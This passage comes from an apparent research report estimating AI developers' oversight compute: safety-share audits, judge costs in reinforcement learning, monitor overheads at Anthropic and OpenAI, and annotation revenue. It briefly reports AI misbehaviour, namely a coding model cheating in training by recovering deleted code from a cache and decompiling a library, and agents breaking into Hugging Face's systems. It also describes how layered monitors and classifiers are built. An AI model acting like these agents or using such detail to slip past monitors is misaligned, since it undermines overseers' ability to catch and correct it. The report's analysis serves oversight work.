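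Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is plausible for total compute, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and there are invoices for them. It is less convincing for how compute is divided between safety and capability, which depends on judgments about what research is for and what it might lead to.

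Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even with those incentives. That figure is a forecast, since nobody has built the system yet. Lifland rates the project's confidence in the wider case for disclosures as only medium.

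Whether a 6 percent error is small depends on what the figure is used for. Dean and Larsen give an example of a slowdown in which capability research drops from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. If their 6 percent refers to all of the company's compute, an auditor could still clearly see that drop. But in their example of an unrestricted company, safety research takes at most 4 percent of compute, so an error of 6 points could be larger than the amount being measured.

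How much an evasion distorts the reported safety share depends on its type. Two of the evasions that most worry Dean and Larsen are using outside compute and mislabeling capability research. If the company in the example secretly used outside compute equal to 6 percent of its own, its safety share would fall only from 4 percent to about 3.8 percent. If it had mislabeled capability work as safety research, the real share could be close to zero. An auditor who cares mainly about the safety share should therefore spend most of their time on the projects labeled as safety. There are relatively few of these, so checking them is also much less work than checking everything else.

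Dean and Larsen point out that both evasions can happen without a deliberate lie. Once people know that a number matters, teams tend to describe their work in whatever way improves it, and they start to count projects only slightly connected to safety as safety work. Dean and Larsen also worry that executives will deceive the auditor and that staff will hide work from the executives. But they expect that a legal duty to report would lead to a lot of checking inside the company, since its chief executive and board would not want to sign a false statement.

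Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. Their tasks would include monitoring measurements such as the compute allocation. Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that evaluators have begun this kind of work. He also proposes that the law require testing, auditing and evaluators inside AI companies.

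An outside evaluator may see much more of a company's evidence than the public does. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

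An audit of compute would probably face the same difficulty. A company could publish its overall percentages without revealing much, but descriptions of its research projects' goals might be valuable to a competitor. Readers need those descriptions to judge whether a project belongs under safety. If the company may redact them, the public has to rely on the auditor's judgment about which projects count as safety, which is the part of the calculation that is easiest to get wrong.

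## Estimating the compute spent on feedback during training

Outsiders can estimate some oversight compute without a company's logs. In reinforcement learning, the compute needed to judge a model's answers depends mainly on the size of the judge model and the number of tokens it processes and generates. Technical reports often give enough information to estimate both, and a few also give the size of post-training relative to pretraining.

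### The judge's share of reinforcement learning

Suppose that a model with N parameters writes an answer of G tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, writing the answer costs 2NG operations and updating the model on it costs 6NG. A judge with M parameters reads the answer and writes J tokens of its own, such as an explanation and a grade, which costs 2M(G + J). The judge's share of the total is

2M(G + J) ÷ (2NG + 6NG + 2M(G + J))

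Dividing everything by 2NG, and writing m for M/N and j for J/G, gives

m(1 + j) ÷ (4 + m(1 + j))

The share doesn't depend on the number of answers, so training for twice as long doesn't change it. If the judge writes one token for every five in the answer, j is 0.2. A judge as large as the model then uses 1.2 ÷ 5.2, or about 23 percent, of the operations. A judge one tenth the size uses 0.12 ÷ 4.12, or about 3 percent.

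| What the judge writes | Judge as large as the model | Judge one tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Only a score | 20% | 2.4% |
| One fifth as much as the answer | 23% | 2.9% |
| As much as the answer | 33% | 4.8% |

A judge can realistically be as large as the model it scores. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its reward models the same architecture as the model they scored, plus a component that outputs a number. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also grades answers to hard-to-verify tasks against rubrics.

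Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N and M should count only the active parameters. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion, so using the full number would overstate its compute by a factor of about 33.

Wilhelm and Kao's *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) provides a check on the formula. They trained small models on mathematics problems and divided the operations among writing answers, updating the model and judging. With rule-based rewards, updates took about 72 percent of operations in the best runs, and writing took nearly all the rest. When a 7-billion-parameter judge scored a 3-billion-parameter model, the share used for updates fell to about 44 percent.

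Wilhelm and Kao's accounting implies that this judge took about 40 percent of the compute. It reads every token the model writes, so it uses 7/3 as much compute as the writing. If writing takes 28 units and updating takes 72, judging takes about 65 of a total of 165, and updating takes 44 percent, as they found. The formula gives 37 percent for a judge of that size that returns only a score. This is slightly lower because Wilhelm and Kao trained only a small set of added weights, so their updates took less compute.

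### What the formula leaves out

Chips work less efficiently when a model writes than when it reads or trains. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), for example, assumes 40 percent utilization for ordinary training and less for writing answers in reinforcement learning. Suppose an operation takes five times as much chip time in writing as in reading or training. The equal-sized judge that writes a fifth as much as the answer then takes 20 percent of GPU-hours, compared with 23 percent of operations. If it returns only a score, it takes 11 percent of GPU-hours, compared with 20 percent of operations. Written judgments therefore take more GPU-hours relative to scores than the operation counts suggest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that judges that write can be about five times slower than those that only return a number.

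Caching can greatly reduce the compute used for judging. A model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so if it judges its own answer right after writing it, it may not have to process the answer again. The judge's compute then falls to 2MJ, and the equal-sized judge takes about 5 percent. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this reuse for side tasks in a chatbot, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search. A separate judge with different weights has to process the whole answer.

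Companies may also want several judgments of each answer. Four judgments by the equal-sized judge would take 55 percent of all operations, and four by the smaller one 11 percent. Combining judgments into one call lowers the cost. *RubricEM* (2026) describes training a research agent with a judge that writes one set of rubrics per question and scores each of eight attempts in a single call. By its estimate, this costs 60 to 70 percent less than resending the long transcript for every rubric. The judge ran through a paid interface, so the 10,368 GPU-hours of the main training run do not include its compute.

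Reinforcement learning often uses other models besides the judge. If a reference copy of the model processes each answer to limit how far training drifts, that adds 2NG operations and lowers the equal-sized judge's share from 23 to 19 percent. Some algorithms also train a second network to predict rewards. If that network is as large as the model, it adds roughly another 6NG, and the judge's share falls further, to 13 percent.

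The judge may also need training. DeepSeek built the helpfulness judge for R1 from 66,000 pairs of answers and had an earlier model compare each pair four times. For V4, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the judging as well. Each update on a judgment processes both the answer and the judgment, so it takes 6M(G + J) operations. If an equal-sized judge were trained on every judgment, judging and training the judge would together take 55 percent of operations.

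Measured GPU-hours also include time that GPUs spend waiting. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a run that took 8.8 hours on four GPUs with one that used a model as judge and took 11.7 hours on five. Training time rose by 33 percent, but GPU-hours rose by 66 percent, from 35.2 to 58.5. The extra 23.3 GPU-hours are 40 percent of the new total. The GPU reserved for the judge accounts for about half of the increase, and most of the rest is probably time that the other GPUs spent waiting.

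Better scheduling can shorten the wait for feedback without reducing the amount of judging. In *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, judging while the agents were still working cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. Elapsed time alone can therefore understate the compute spent on feedback. *RRC* (2026) reports almost the same training time as its baseline for a method that ranks answers with AI judges, but the judges run in parallel and still use chips.

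### Automatic tests and proof checkers

When a short program can check an answer, feedback usually accounts for almost none of the training compute. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), a formula scores the model's numerical predictions. Scoring 48 predictions took 0.3 seconds, less than 0.2 percent of a typical training step of 208 seconds.

Running code takes longer, but it mostly uses ordinary processors. DeepSeek notes that R1's rule-based checks needed no GPU memory but could be slow, so it ran them while the GPUs were doing other work. A proof checker such as Lean, which tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, also runs on ordinary processors. Most of the compute goes to the model, which has to write the proof in a language the checker accepts. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's mathematics training because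 it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

Tests can still be a noticeable expense when the model is small. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a study of how to choose among many candidate answers, estimated that a model with 3 billion parameters needed 26 to 40 GPU-hours to write about 168,000 programs. Testing 42,496 programs took another 250 to 400 processor-hours. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour and 3 cents per processor-hour, those tests cost about $8 to $12, while writing the same number of programs costs about $7 to $10. A learned judge scored them in 2 to 3 GPU-hours, which would be cheaper than the tests. With a much larger model, writing would cost more and the tests would cost the same, so the tests would be a smaller share of the total.

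### Post-training compared with pretraining

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the usual historical baseline. OpenAI reported that pretraining the underlying model, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6 percent of the pretraining compute. Even if a judge as large as the model had used a fifth of those 60, judging would have used only about 0.3 percent as much compute as pretraining.

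*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the feedback stage took about 0.2 percent as much compute as pretraining, an eighth of OpenAI's own figure. The estimate may rest roughly on a comparison of token counts, since the 256,000 answers used in reinforcement learning, at 2,048 tokens each, come to 0.17 percent of the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's figure also includes the compute spent on ordinary pretraining examples, which the company mixed in to preserve the model's other skills.

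According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours. Post-training took 5,000, or 0.2 percent as much. But V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 GPU-hours do not appear to include training them. The R1 project, which began from V3's base model, used 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5 percent as much as V3's pretraining. The percentage would probably be lower if measured in operations, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

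A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that post-training used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining here means V3's original 2.66 million GPU-hours, post-training took over 266,000 GPU-hours, almost twice as much as the R1 project. If it means only the extra pretraining on about 946 billion tokens just before post-training, the amount could be far smaller.

Other companies give rougher figures. In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* described reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that this training used ten times as much compute as the reinforcement learning for Grok 3. Neither source gives the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. "Pretraining scale" may mean that the two used about the same amount of compute, but it could also refer to the number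 of chips.

In February 2026, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training its coding model had used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor makes programming tools and specializes its models for coding, so its ratio of post-training to pretraining compute may be unusually high.

| Model | Date of report | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
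| InstructGPT | March 2022 | 1.8%, including fine-tuning | Operations |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% of V3's pretraining | GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "At pretraining scale" | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% | Not stated |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than 100% | Not stated |

These ratios have clearly risen, but they may not keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes from experiments with small models that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most.

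The judge's share of a whole training run's compute is its share of reinforcement learning compute times r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute. The table assumes that a learned judge scores every answer and writes a fifth as much as it reads.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Judge one tenth the size | Judge as large as the model |
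|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

### How much of the judging counts as oversight

Most feedback in training rewards the model for being right or useful. xAI trained Grok 4 on problems with checkable answers, at first mainly in mathematics and code and then in many more fields. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method in which an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model in training tries to rebuild it, and the program's tests determine the reward. This improves the model's programming but does little to make it safer.

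More than half of the roughly 150,000 prompts used to train DeepSeek-R1 were problems in mathematics, code, science or logic that rules could check. Most of the rest concerned helpfulness, and 12,000 (about 8 percent) concerned harmlessness. The second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps. Reward models scored answers only in the last 400, because with longer use DeepSeek-R1 might have learned to exploit their mistakes.

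If those 400 steps drew on the prompts in proportion, judging took less than 3 percent of the operations in the second stage. Applying that share to all 41,000 GPU-hours spent on R1 itself gives about 1,100 GPU-hours, including about 190 for harmlessness. Both figures are probably too high, because the first stage used no learned judges and answers to general questions are usually shorter than solutions to math problems. The last column in the table adds V3's pretraining and the 119,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek spent extending the length of text V3 could handle.

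| What counts as oversight | GPU-hours | Share of the R1 project | Share including pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: safety research only | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Middle: judging for harmlessness | 190 | 0.13% | 0.006% |
| Broad: all judging by learned models | 1,100 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| Broad, counting all post-training | 147,000 | 100% | 5% |

The narrow figure is zero because scoring answers in a production run isn't research.

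A developer that relies more on learned judges would have much higher figures. Suppose that reinforcement learning uses as many operations as pretraining, that a judge the same size as the model scores a third of the answers, and that a tenth of its judgments concern harmlessness. Judging then takes about 9 percent of the compute for reinforcement learning, or 4.5 percent of the compute for the whole run, which is the broad figure. The middle figure, which counts only the harmlessness judgments, is about 0.45 percent, and the narrow figure is still zero.

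Research compute also includes experiments, and Denain and Wu found that final runs use a minority of it. If final runs take a tenth of research compute and the experiments involve no judging, the broad figure falls from 4.5 to 0.45 percent. If the experiments involve as much judging as the final run, it stays at 4.5 percent.

Some kinds of feedback are hard to classify as judging. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ways of solving a problem. To score eight sets of suggestions, a larger model writes 128 answers for each set, and a judge checks all 1,024. Nearly all the training compute goes to calculating the reward, but the larger model uses much of that compute to solve problems, which is not oversight in any ordinary sense.

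DeepSeek-V4's final training stage raises a similar problem. More than ten specialist models act as teachers, and the main model learns to match their predictions on text it generated. A teacher the same size as the main model uses as much compute to process an answer as a judge that returns only a score, or 20 percent of operations. If ten teachers processed every answer, they would account for 71 percent. The teachers are meant to pass on skills, so counting their compute as oversight would make even the broad figure misleading.

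Checks for cheating are more clearly oversight. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor used AI monitoring tools to discover and diagnose such problems. In one case, the model had recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it had decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Such checks can use little compute because they don't have to cover every answer. If a monitor as large as the model reads one transcript in a hundred and writes a fifth as much as it reads, it adds only 0.3 percent to the compute used to write answers and update the model.

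## Estimating the compute spent on monitoring models in use

The compute a monitor needs depends on how much of the traffic it covers, how many tokens it processes and how much compute it uses per token. Few companies publish all three, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each stated an overhead for at least one system, so a rough estimate can be compared with their figures.

### The overhead formula

The extra compute that a monitor adds, as a fraction of the compute of the model it watches, is

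overhead = coverage × (monitor's tokens ÷ model's tokens) × relative price

Coverage is the fraction of traffic that the monitor checks. It should be measured by compute rather than by number of conversations, because one long agent session can use more compute than thousands of short chats. The middle term compares how many tokens the monitor and the model each process in a typical session, counting both reading and writing. The relative price is the monitor's cost per token compared with the model's.

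Writing a token costs more than reading one, so the estimate should give written tokens more weight. Suppose a written token costs as much as five read tokens, and a model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500. The model's total cost is then equivalent to reading 4,500 tokens. A monitor that reads all 2,500 tokens and writes a 20-token verdict does the equivalent of reading 2,600. If the monitor costs a tenth as much per token as the model, its overhead is 2,600 ÷ 4,500 × 0.1, or 5.8 percent.

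| Monitor | Coverage | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the model's price, short verdict | All traffic | 5.8% |
| A tenth of the model's price, short verdict | Half of traffic | 2.9% |
| A tenth of the model's price, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | All traffic | 16.7% |
| Same price as the model, short verdict | All traffic | 57.8% |

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) report in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that large commercial models cost roughly ten times as much per token as small ones. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. Small monitors did well on some threats and badly on others. When a harmful task was spread over several requests, a monitor with 27 billion parameters ranked a harmful session above a harmless one 95 percent of the time. A 2-billion-parameter version did so 90 percent of the time, using roughly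 a thirteenth of the operations per token. When the harmful instruction came from a tool's output, the larger monitor scored 98 percent on the same measure and the smaller one 81 percent.

In tests by Pramod and colleagues, letting the monitor reason before giving its verdict multiplied the tokens it wrote by between 38 and 113. The reasoning slightly improved the rankings of monitors built on one model and slightly worsened those of monitors built on another, so the money for the extra tokens would have been better spent elsewhere.

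Some monitors average several verdicts to get a steadier score. The monitor has to read the session only once, so in the example above, five short verdicts raise the overhead from 5.8 to 6.7 percent. Five verdicts with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each raise it to 61 percent.

### Reading each message once or re-reading the session

An AI agent repeatedly writes a message, uses a tool and reads the result, so a session can contain dozens or hundreds of messages. In Pramod and colleagues' cost model, how fast the monitor's cost grows depends on what it reads at each step.

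Suppose a session has N messages of equal length. A monitor that judges each message alone reads N messages in total, so the compute it uses grows linearly with the length of the session.

A monitor that re-reads the whole history at every step reads one message at the first step, two at the second and N at the last. The total is

1 + 2 + ... + N = N(N + 1) ÷ 2

For long sessions this is close to N² ÷ 2, so doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples the compute. The last column of the table assumes that the monitor uses caching, and that reusing stored results takes a tenth as much compute as reading the text again.

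| Messages in the session | Each message read once | Whole history re-read at every step | Re-reading with stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 595 |

*Costs are in units of one message read at full price.*

At 500 tokens a message, the 100-message session takes 50,000 tokens to read once and about 2.5 million to re-read at every step. Going from 10 messages to 100 multiplies the tokens read by 10 if the monitor reads the session once, and by 92 if it re-reads the session at every step. The monitor's output grows only linearly in either case, since it gives one verdict per step.

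The effect on overhead is smaller if the agent also reprocesses its history at every step, because both costs then grow together. The effect is larger when only the agent stores its results. Suppose the monitor runs on a model a tenth as expensive as the agent's. Counting only reading, a 100-message session costs 595 units for an agent with stored results. The monitor adds 505 units without stored results, an overhead of 85 percent, or 59.5 units with them, an overhead of 10 percent.

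Checking less often also reduces the compute needed. In a 100-message session, a monitor that re-reads the history after every tenth message reads 10 + 20 + ... + 100 = 550 messages, about a ninth of the 5,050 it would read if it checked after every message. Pramod and colleagues note that the length of real sessions and the frequency of checks matter more in practice than the theoretical growth rate.

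A monitor that needs to see a session's whole history uses the least compute if it reads that history once, after the session ends. OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, worked this way, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Its compute use therefore grew linearly with the length of the session, but it could not stop an agent halfway through a harmful task.

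Re-reading the history does make monitors more accurate. With false alarms limited to 10 percent of harmless sessions, a monitor given only the current message caught 78 percent of the harmful tasks spread over several requests, while one that checked each of the agent's actions against the full history caught 94 percent. The history probably matters more in longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

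### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

Most sessions are harmless, so a company can save compute by using a cheap check to decide which ones deserve a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which an inexpensive first layer rejected the vast majority of negative examples. The average cost per session is

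cost of first check + fraction passed on × cost of second check

The table gives the second check a cost of 100 units.

| Cost of first check | Fraction passed on | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No first check | 100% | 100 |
| 33 | 10% | 43 |
| 33 | 5.5% | 39 |
| Almost nothing | 10% | 10 |
| Almost nothing | 5.5% | 5.5 |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic has used the arrangements in the second and last rows. In the second row, the first check accounts for 77 percent of the average compute because it runs on everything. Cutting that check's compute to almost nothing therefore saves far more than having it send fewer sessions on for further checks.

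The first check can add almost no compute if it is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the monitored model already computes while it answers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

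The first check can also be overcautious. When it wrongly flags a harmless conversation, the company spends compute on a second check, but the user still gets an answer. A company can therefore set the first check to flag nearly everything suspicious and use the second to filter out false alarms.

The saving depends on the traffic. On a collection of past attempts to obtain dangerous information, Anthropic's combination of a probe and a small classifier used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. On real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent to the classifier, which implies using about an eighteenth of the compute. *Exstill* (2026) describes a similar Google system in which a probe passes about 8 percent of traffic to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and does better than Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. By the formula, passing on 8 percent should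 take at least a twelfth of the compute needed to run Flash on everything. Unless the conversations passed on were much shorter than average, the 8 percent and the fiftieth probably describe different settings or different traffic.

### Why Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that block dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured a system in which one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Together they added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model.

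That was already an improvement on Anthropic's prototype. Anthropic built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded, so their relative price per token was about 1. It built the later system's classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported the compute of four designs relative to an older design that checked prompts and answers separately. The last column of the table converts their figures into overheads by assuming that the older design added 23.7 percent to compute.

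| Design | Compute relative to the older design | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 36% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 6.6% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The conversion is approximate. The older design checked answers with a smaller model than the 2025 system did, so its overhead was probably somewhat below 23.7 percent. Still, the final 0.8 percent is close to Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1 percent of compute on traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, as given in *Exstill*.

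The first change raised the system's compute use by half. Anthropic wanted a classifier that could judge an answer in light of the question, and it used a larger model to read the answers. Caching kept the increase from being larger.

Two changes then cut the compute by a factor of 5.4. An updated classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and run more efficiently, accounted for a factor of 3. Checking traffic first with a model about a third of the classifier's size accounted for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula for two checks gives a factor of 2.3 when the first check uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on a tenth of traffic. The reported factor may be lower because the published figures are rounded, or because the conversations passed on are longer.

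Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut the compute by another factor of 8. The formula gives a similar reduction here, from an average of 43 units to 5.5. Anthropic tried this version on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold total reduction, but relative to the second design, which uses more compute than the older one. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold, so dividing the 2025 overhead of 23.7 percent by 40 gives 0.6 percent, which is too low.

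Anthropic seems to have saved compute without weakening protection. Paid testers who tried to get past the monitors found about 19 serious weaknesses per million attempts in the older design and 5 per million in the one that used the least compute. That design also refused only 0.05 percent of real requests. The 2025 system had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a burden on users that measures of compute do not include.

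### What OpenAI's 20 percent covers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

At the time, OpenAI required this monitoring when a model at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also required monitoring of all inference in which Astra, a more capable model it had not yet released, used tools. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the internal use of its most capable models and their main reinforcement learning runs, rather than every run that used tools.

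The percentage applies to inference, so the overhead on a whole training run is lower. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, writing answers took 71 percent of the time in each training step. If monitoring adds 20 percent to that part alone, it adds about 14 percent to the whole step.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first reports the figure correctly, as a share of the monitored workloads, but then describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even if a cluster did nothing but monitored inference, the monitors would take 20 units of compute for every 100 units of inference. That is 20 out of 120, or about a sixth of the cluster.

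OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 1 percent are for systems that do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous information in conversations, and the second check only has to return a score. OpenAI's system looks for unauthorized access, data theft and other harmful actions by agents, which can require reading a long session and working out what the agent was trying to do.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first consists of probes that run on every token the model writes. The others are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI has not published how many sessions reach each layer, so the next table uses invented numbers to show one way the total could come to 20 percent.

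| Layer | Share of monitored compute it checks | Cost relative to what it checks | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100% | Almost nothing | About 0% |
| Model-based reviewer | 10% | Half as much | 5% |
| Investigative agent | 1% | 10 times as much | 10% |
| Automated investigation | 0.1% | 50 times as much | 5% |

In this example, three quarters of the compute goes to investigating the 1 percent of work that looks most suspicious. If the agents' behavior improved so that half as much work reached the last two layers, the overhead would fall to 12.5 percent, even though the probes and the reviewer would do the same work as before.

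A thorough investigation can cost many times as much as reading a session once. METR independently investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyze the evidence, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That comes to about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went to analyzing 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board the agents had used. Reading a 2-million-token transcript once would cost $10, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens.

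A few investigations of major incidents could noticeably raise a company's average monitoring cost, even though they are not routine monitoring. METR's bill was based on the prices OpenAI charges for its models, which may differ from OpenAI's own computing costs.

### From one workload to the whole company

To find monitoring's share of all compute, let s be the fraction of the company's other compute that the monitors cover, and let o be their overhead on it. The share is

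o × s ÷ (1 + o × s)

The denominator of the monitoring share includes the monitors' own compute. With an overhead of 20 percent, the share ranges from 1 percent to nearly 17 percent, depending on coverage.

| Monitored inference as a share of other compute | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

OpenAI has not published its monitoring coverage, so the company-wide share of compute it spends on monitoring is unknown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI has said it will not pass the cost on to customers. Customers' bills therefore won't show how much the monitoring costs.

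OpenAI has also expanded its coverage since August. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards against misaligned behavior by models used by customers and inside the company. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's externally deployed inference that involves tool use, and has said that this takes significant compute.

Suppose monitored research and internal work use 15 of a company's 100 units of compute, and customers' use of tools takes another 25. At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring only the internal work adds 3 units, or 2.9 percent of the new total. Monitoring customers' use as well adds another 5 units and raises the share to 7.4 percent. If the overhead for customers' use is only 5 percent, the share rises to 4.1 percent instead. Applying the August figure to customer traffic would therefore be a mistake without knowing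 what the monitors do there.

The choice of overhead can change the middle estimate of oversight, which includes monitors and safety research. In Dean and Larsen's sample report, serving customers takes 21 percent of all compute, including the part that feeds back into training, and safeguard classifiers take 4 percent. That implies an overhead of 19 percent, which is between Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 figures but much closer to the 2025 figure. At an overhead of 1 percent, the classifiers would need about 0.2 of the original 100 units of compute instead of 4, and the middle estimate would fall from 8 percent of all compute to 4.4 percent.

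## Estimating how much annotation spending pays for oversight

Annotation is the part of oversight spending that goes mainly to people outside the company. AI developers buy much of it from firms such as Surge AI, Scale AI, Mercor and Turing, whose revenues give a rough idea of total annotation spending. The share that pays for oversight is much harder to estimate, because the same lawyer may both teach a model to draft contracts and grade its answers.

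### What developers buy

Annotators' most familiar products are preference ratings and demonstrations (example answers for a model to learn from). Mercor's contractors produce both, according to Palazzolo in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*. Many are experts in fields like software engineering, law and medicine.

Annotation firms also sell rubrics and training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace where an AI agent can practice, with files, software and a way to score the result. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says that Deeptune, which Mercor bought that year, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice on.

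Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests agents on tax work in 50 environments containing 1,789 files, shows why this work needs experts. In one case, a client asks which of two dates would be better for selling a condo. An agent correctly found that both dates met the residence requirement for a tax break but didn't mention that the client would stop meeting it in August 2027. A reviewer would need to know tax law to notice this omission.

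Developers also pay for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. *iMerit's Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India's data annotation jobs* (Ananthu C U, 2026) describes red teaming, model evaluation and oversight as jobs that Indian annotators can move into as routine labeling declines.

### Revenue, run rate and payments to workers

Annual revenue is what a firm earned over a year. An annualized run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it can be far higher than annual revenue when a firm is growing fast. The definitions are not always clear. Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reports that founders and investors are asking whether AI startups properly separate active business from contracts that have not yet produced sales.

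A company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the year, as Mercor's appears to have been in 2025. The Information reported in July 2026, from financial documents, that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts the run rate at the end of 2025 at $760 million, more than twice as much.

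| Company | Revenue over a period | Annualized run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About $361 million in 2025; $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $760 million at the end of 2025; $2 billion in June 2026; $3 billion at the end of October 2026 |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in 2024; $1.4 billion in 2025 | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024; forecast of $2 billion for 2025 | n/a |

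The table leaves out Turing, a private company that doesn't publish accounts. Surge's 2024 revenue comes from SiliconANGLE (2025), which cites Reuters, and its run rate comes from Sacra's *Surge AI*. The 2025 figure is less certain because it comes only from Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*.

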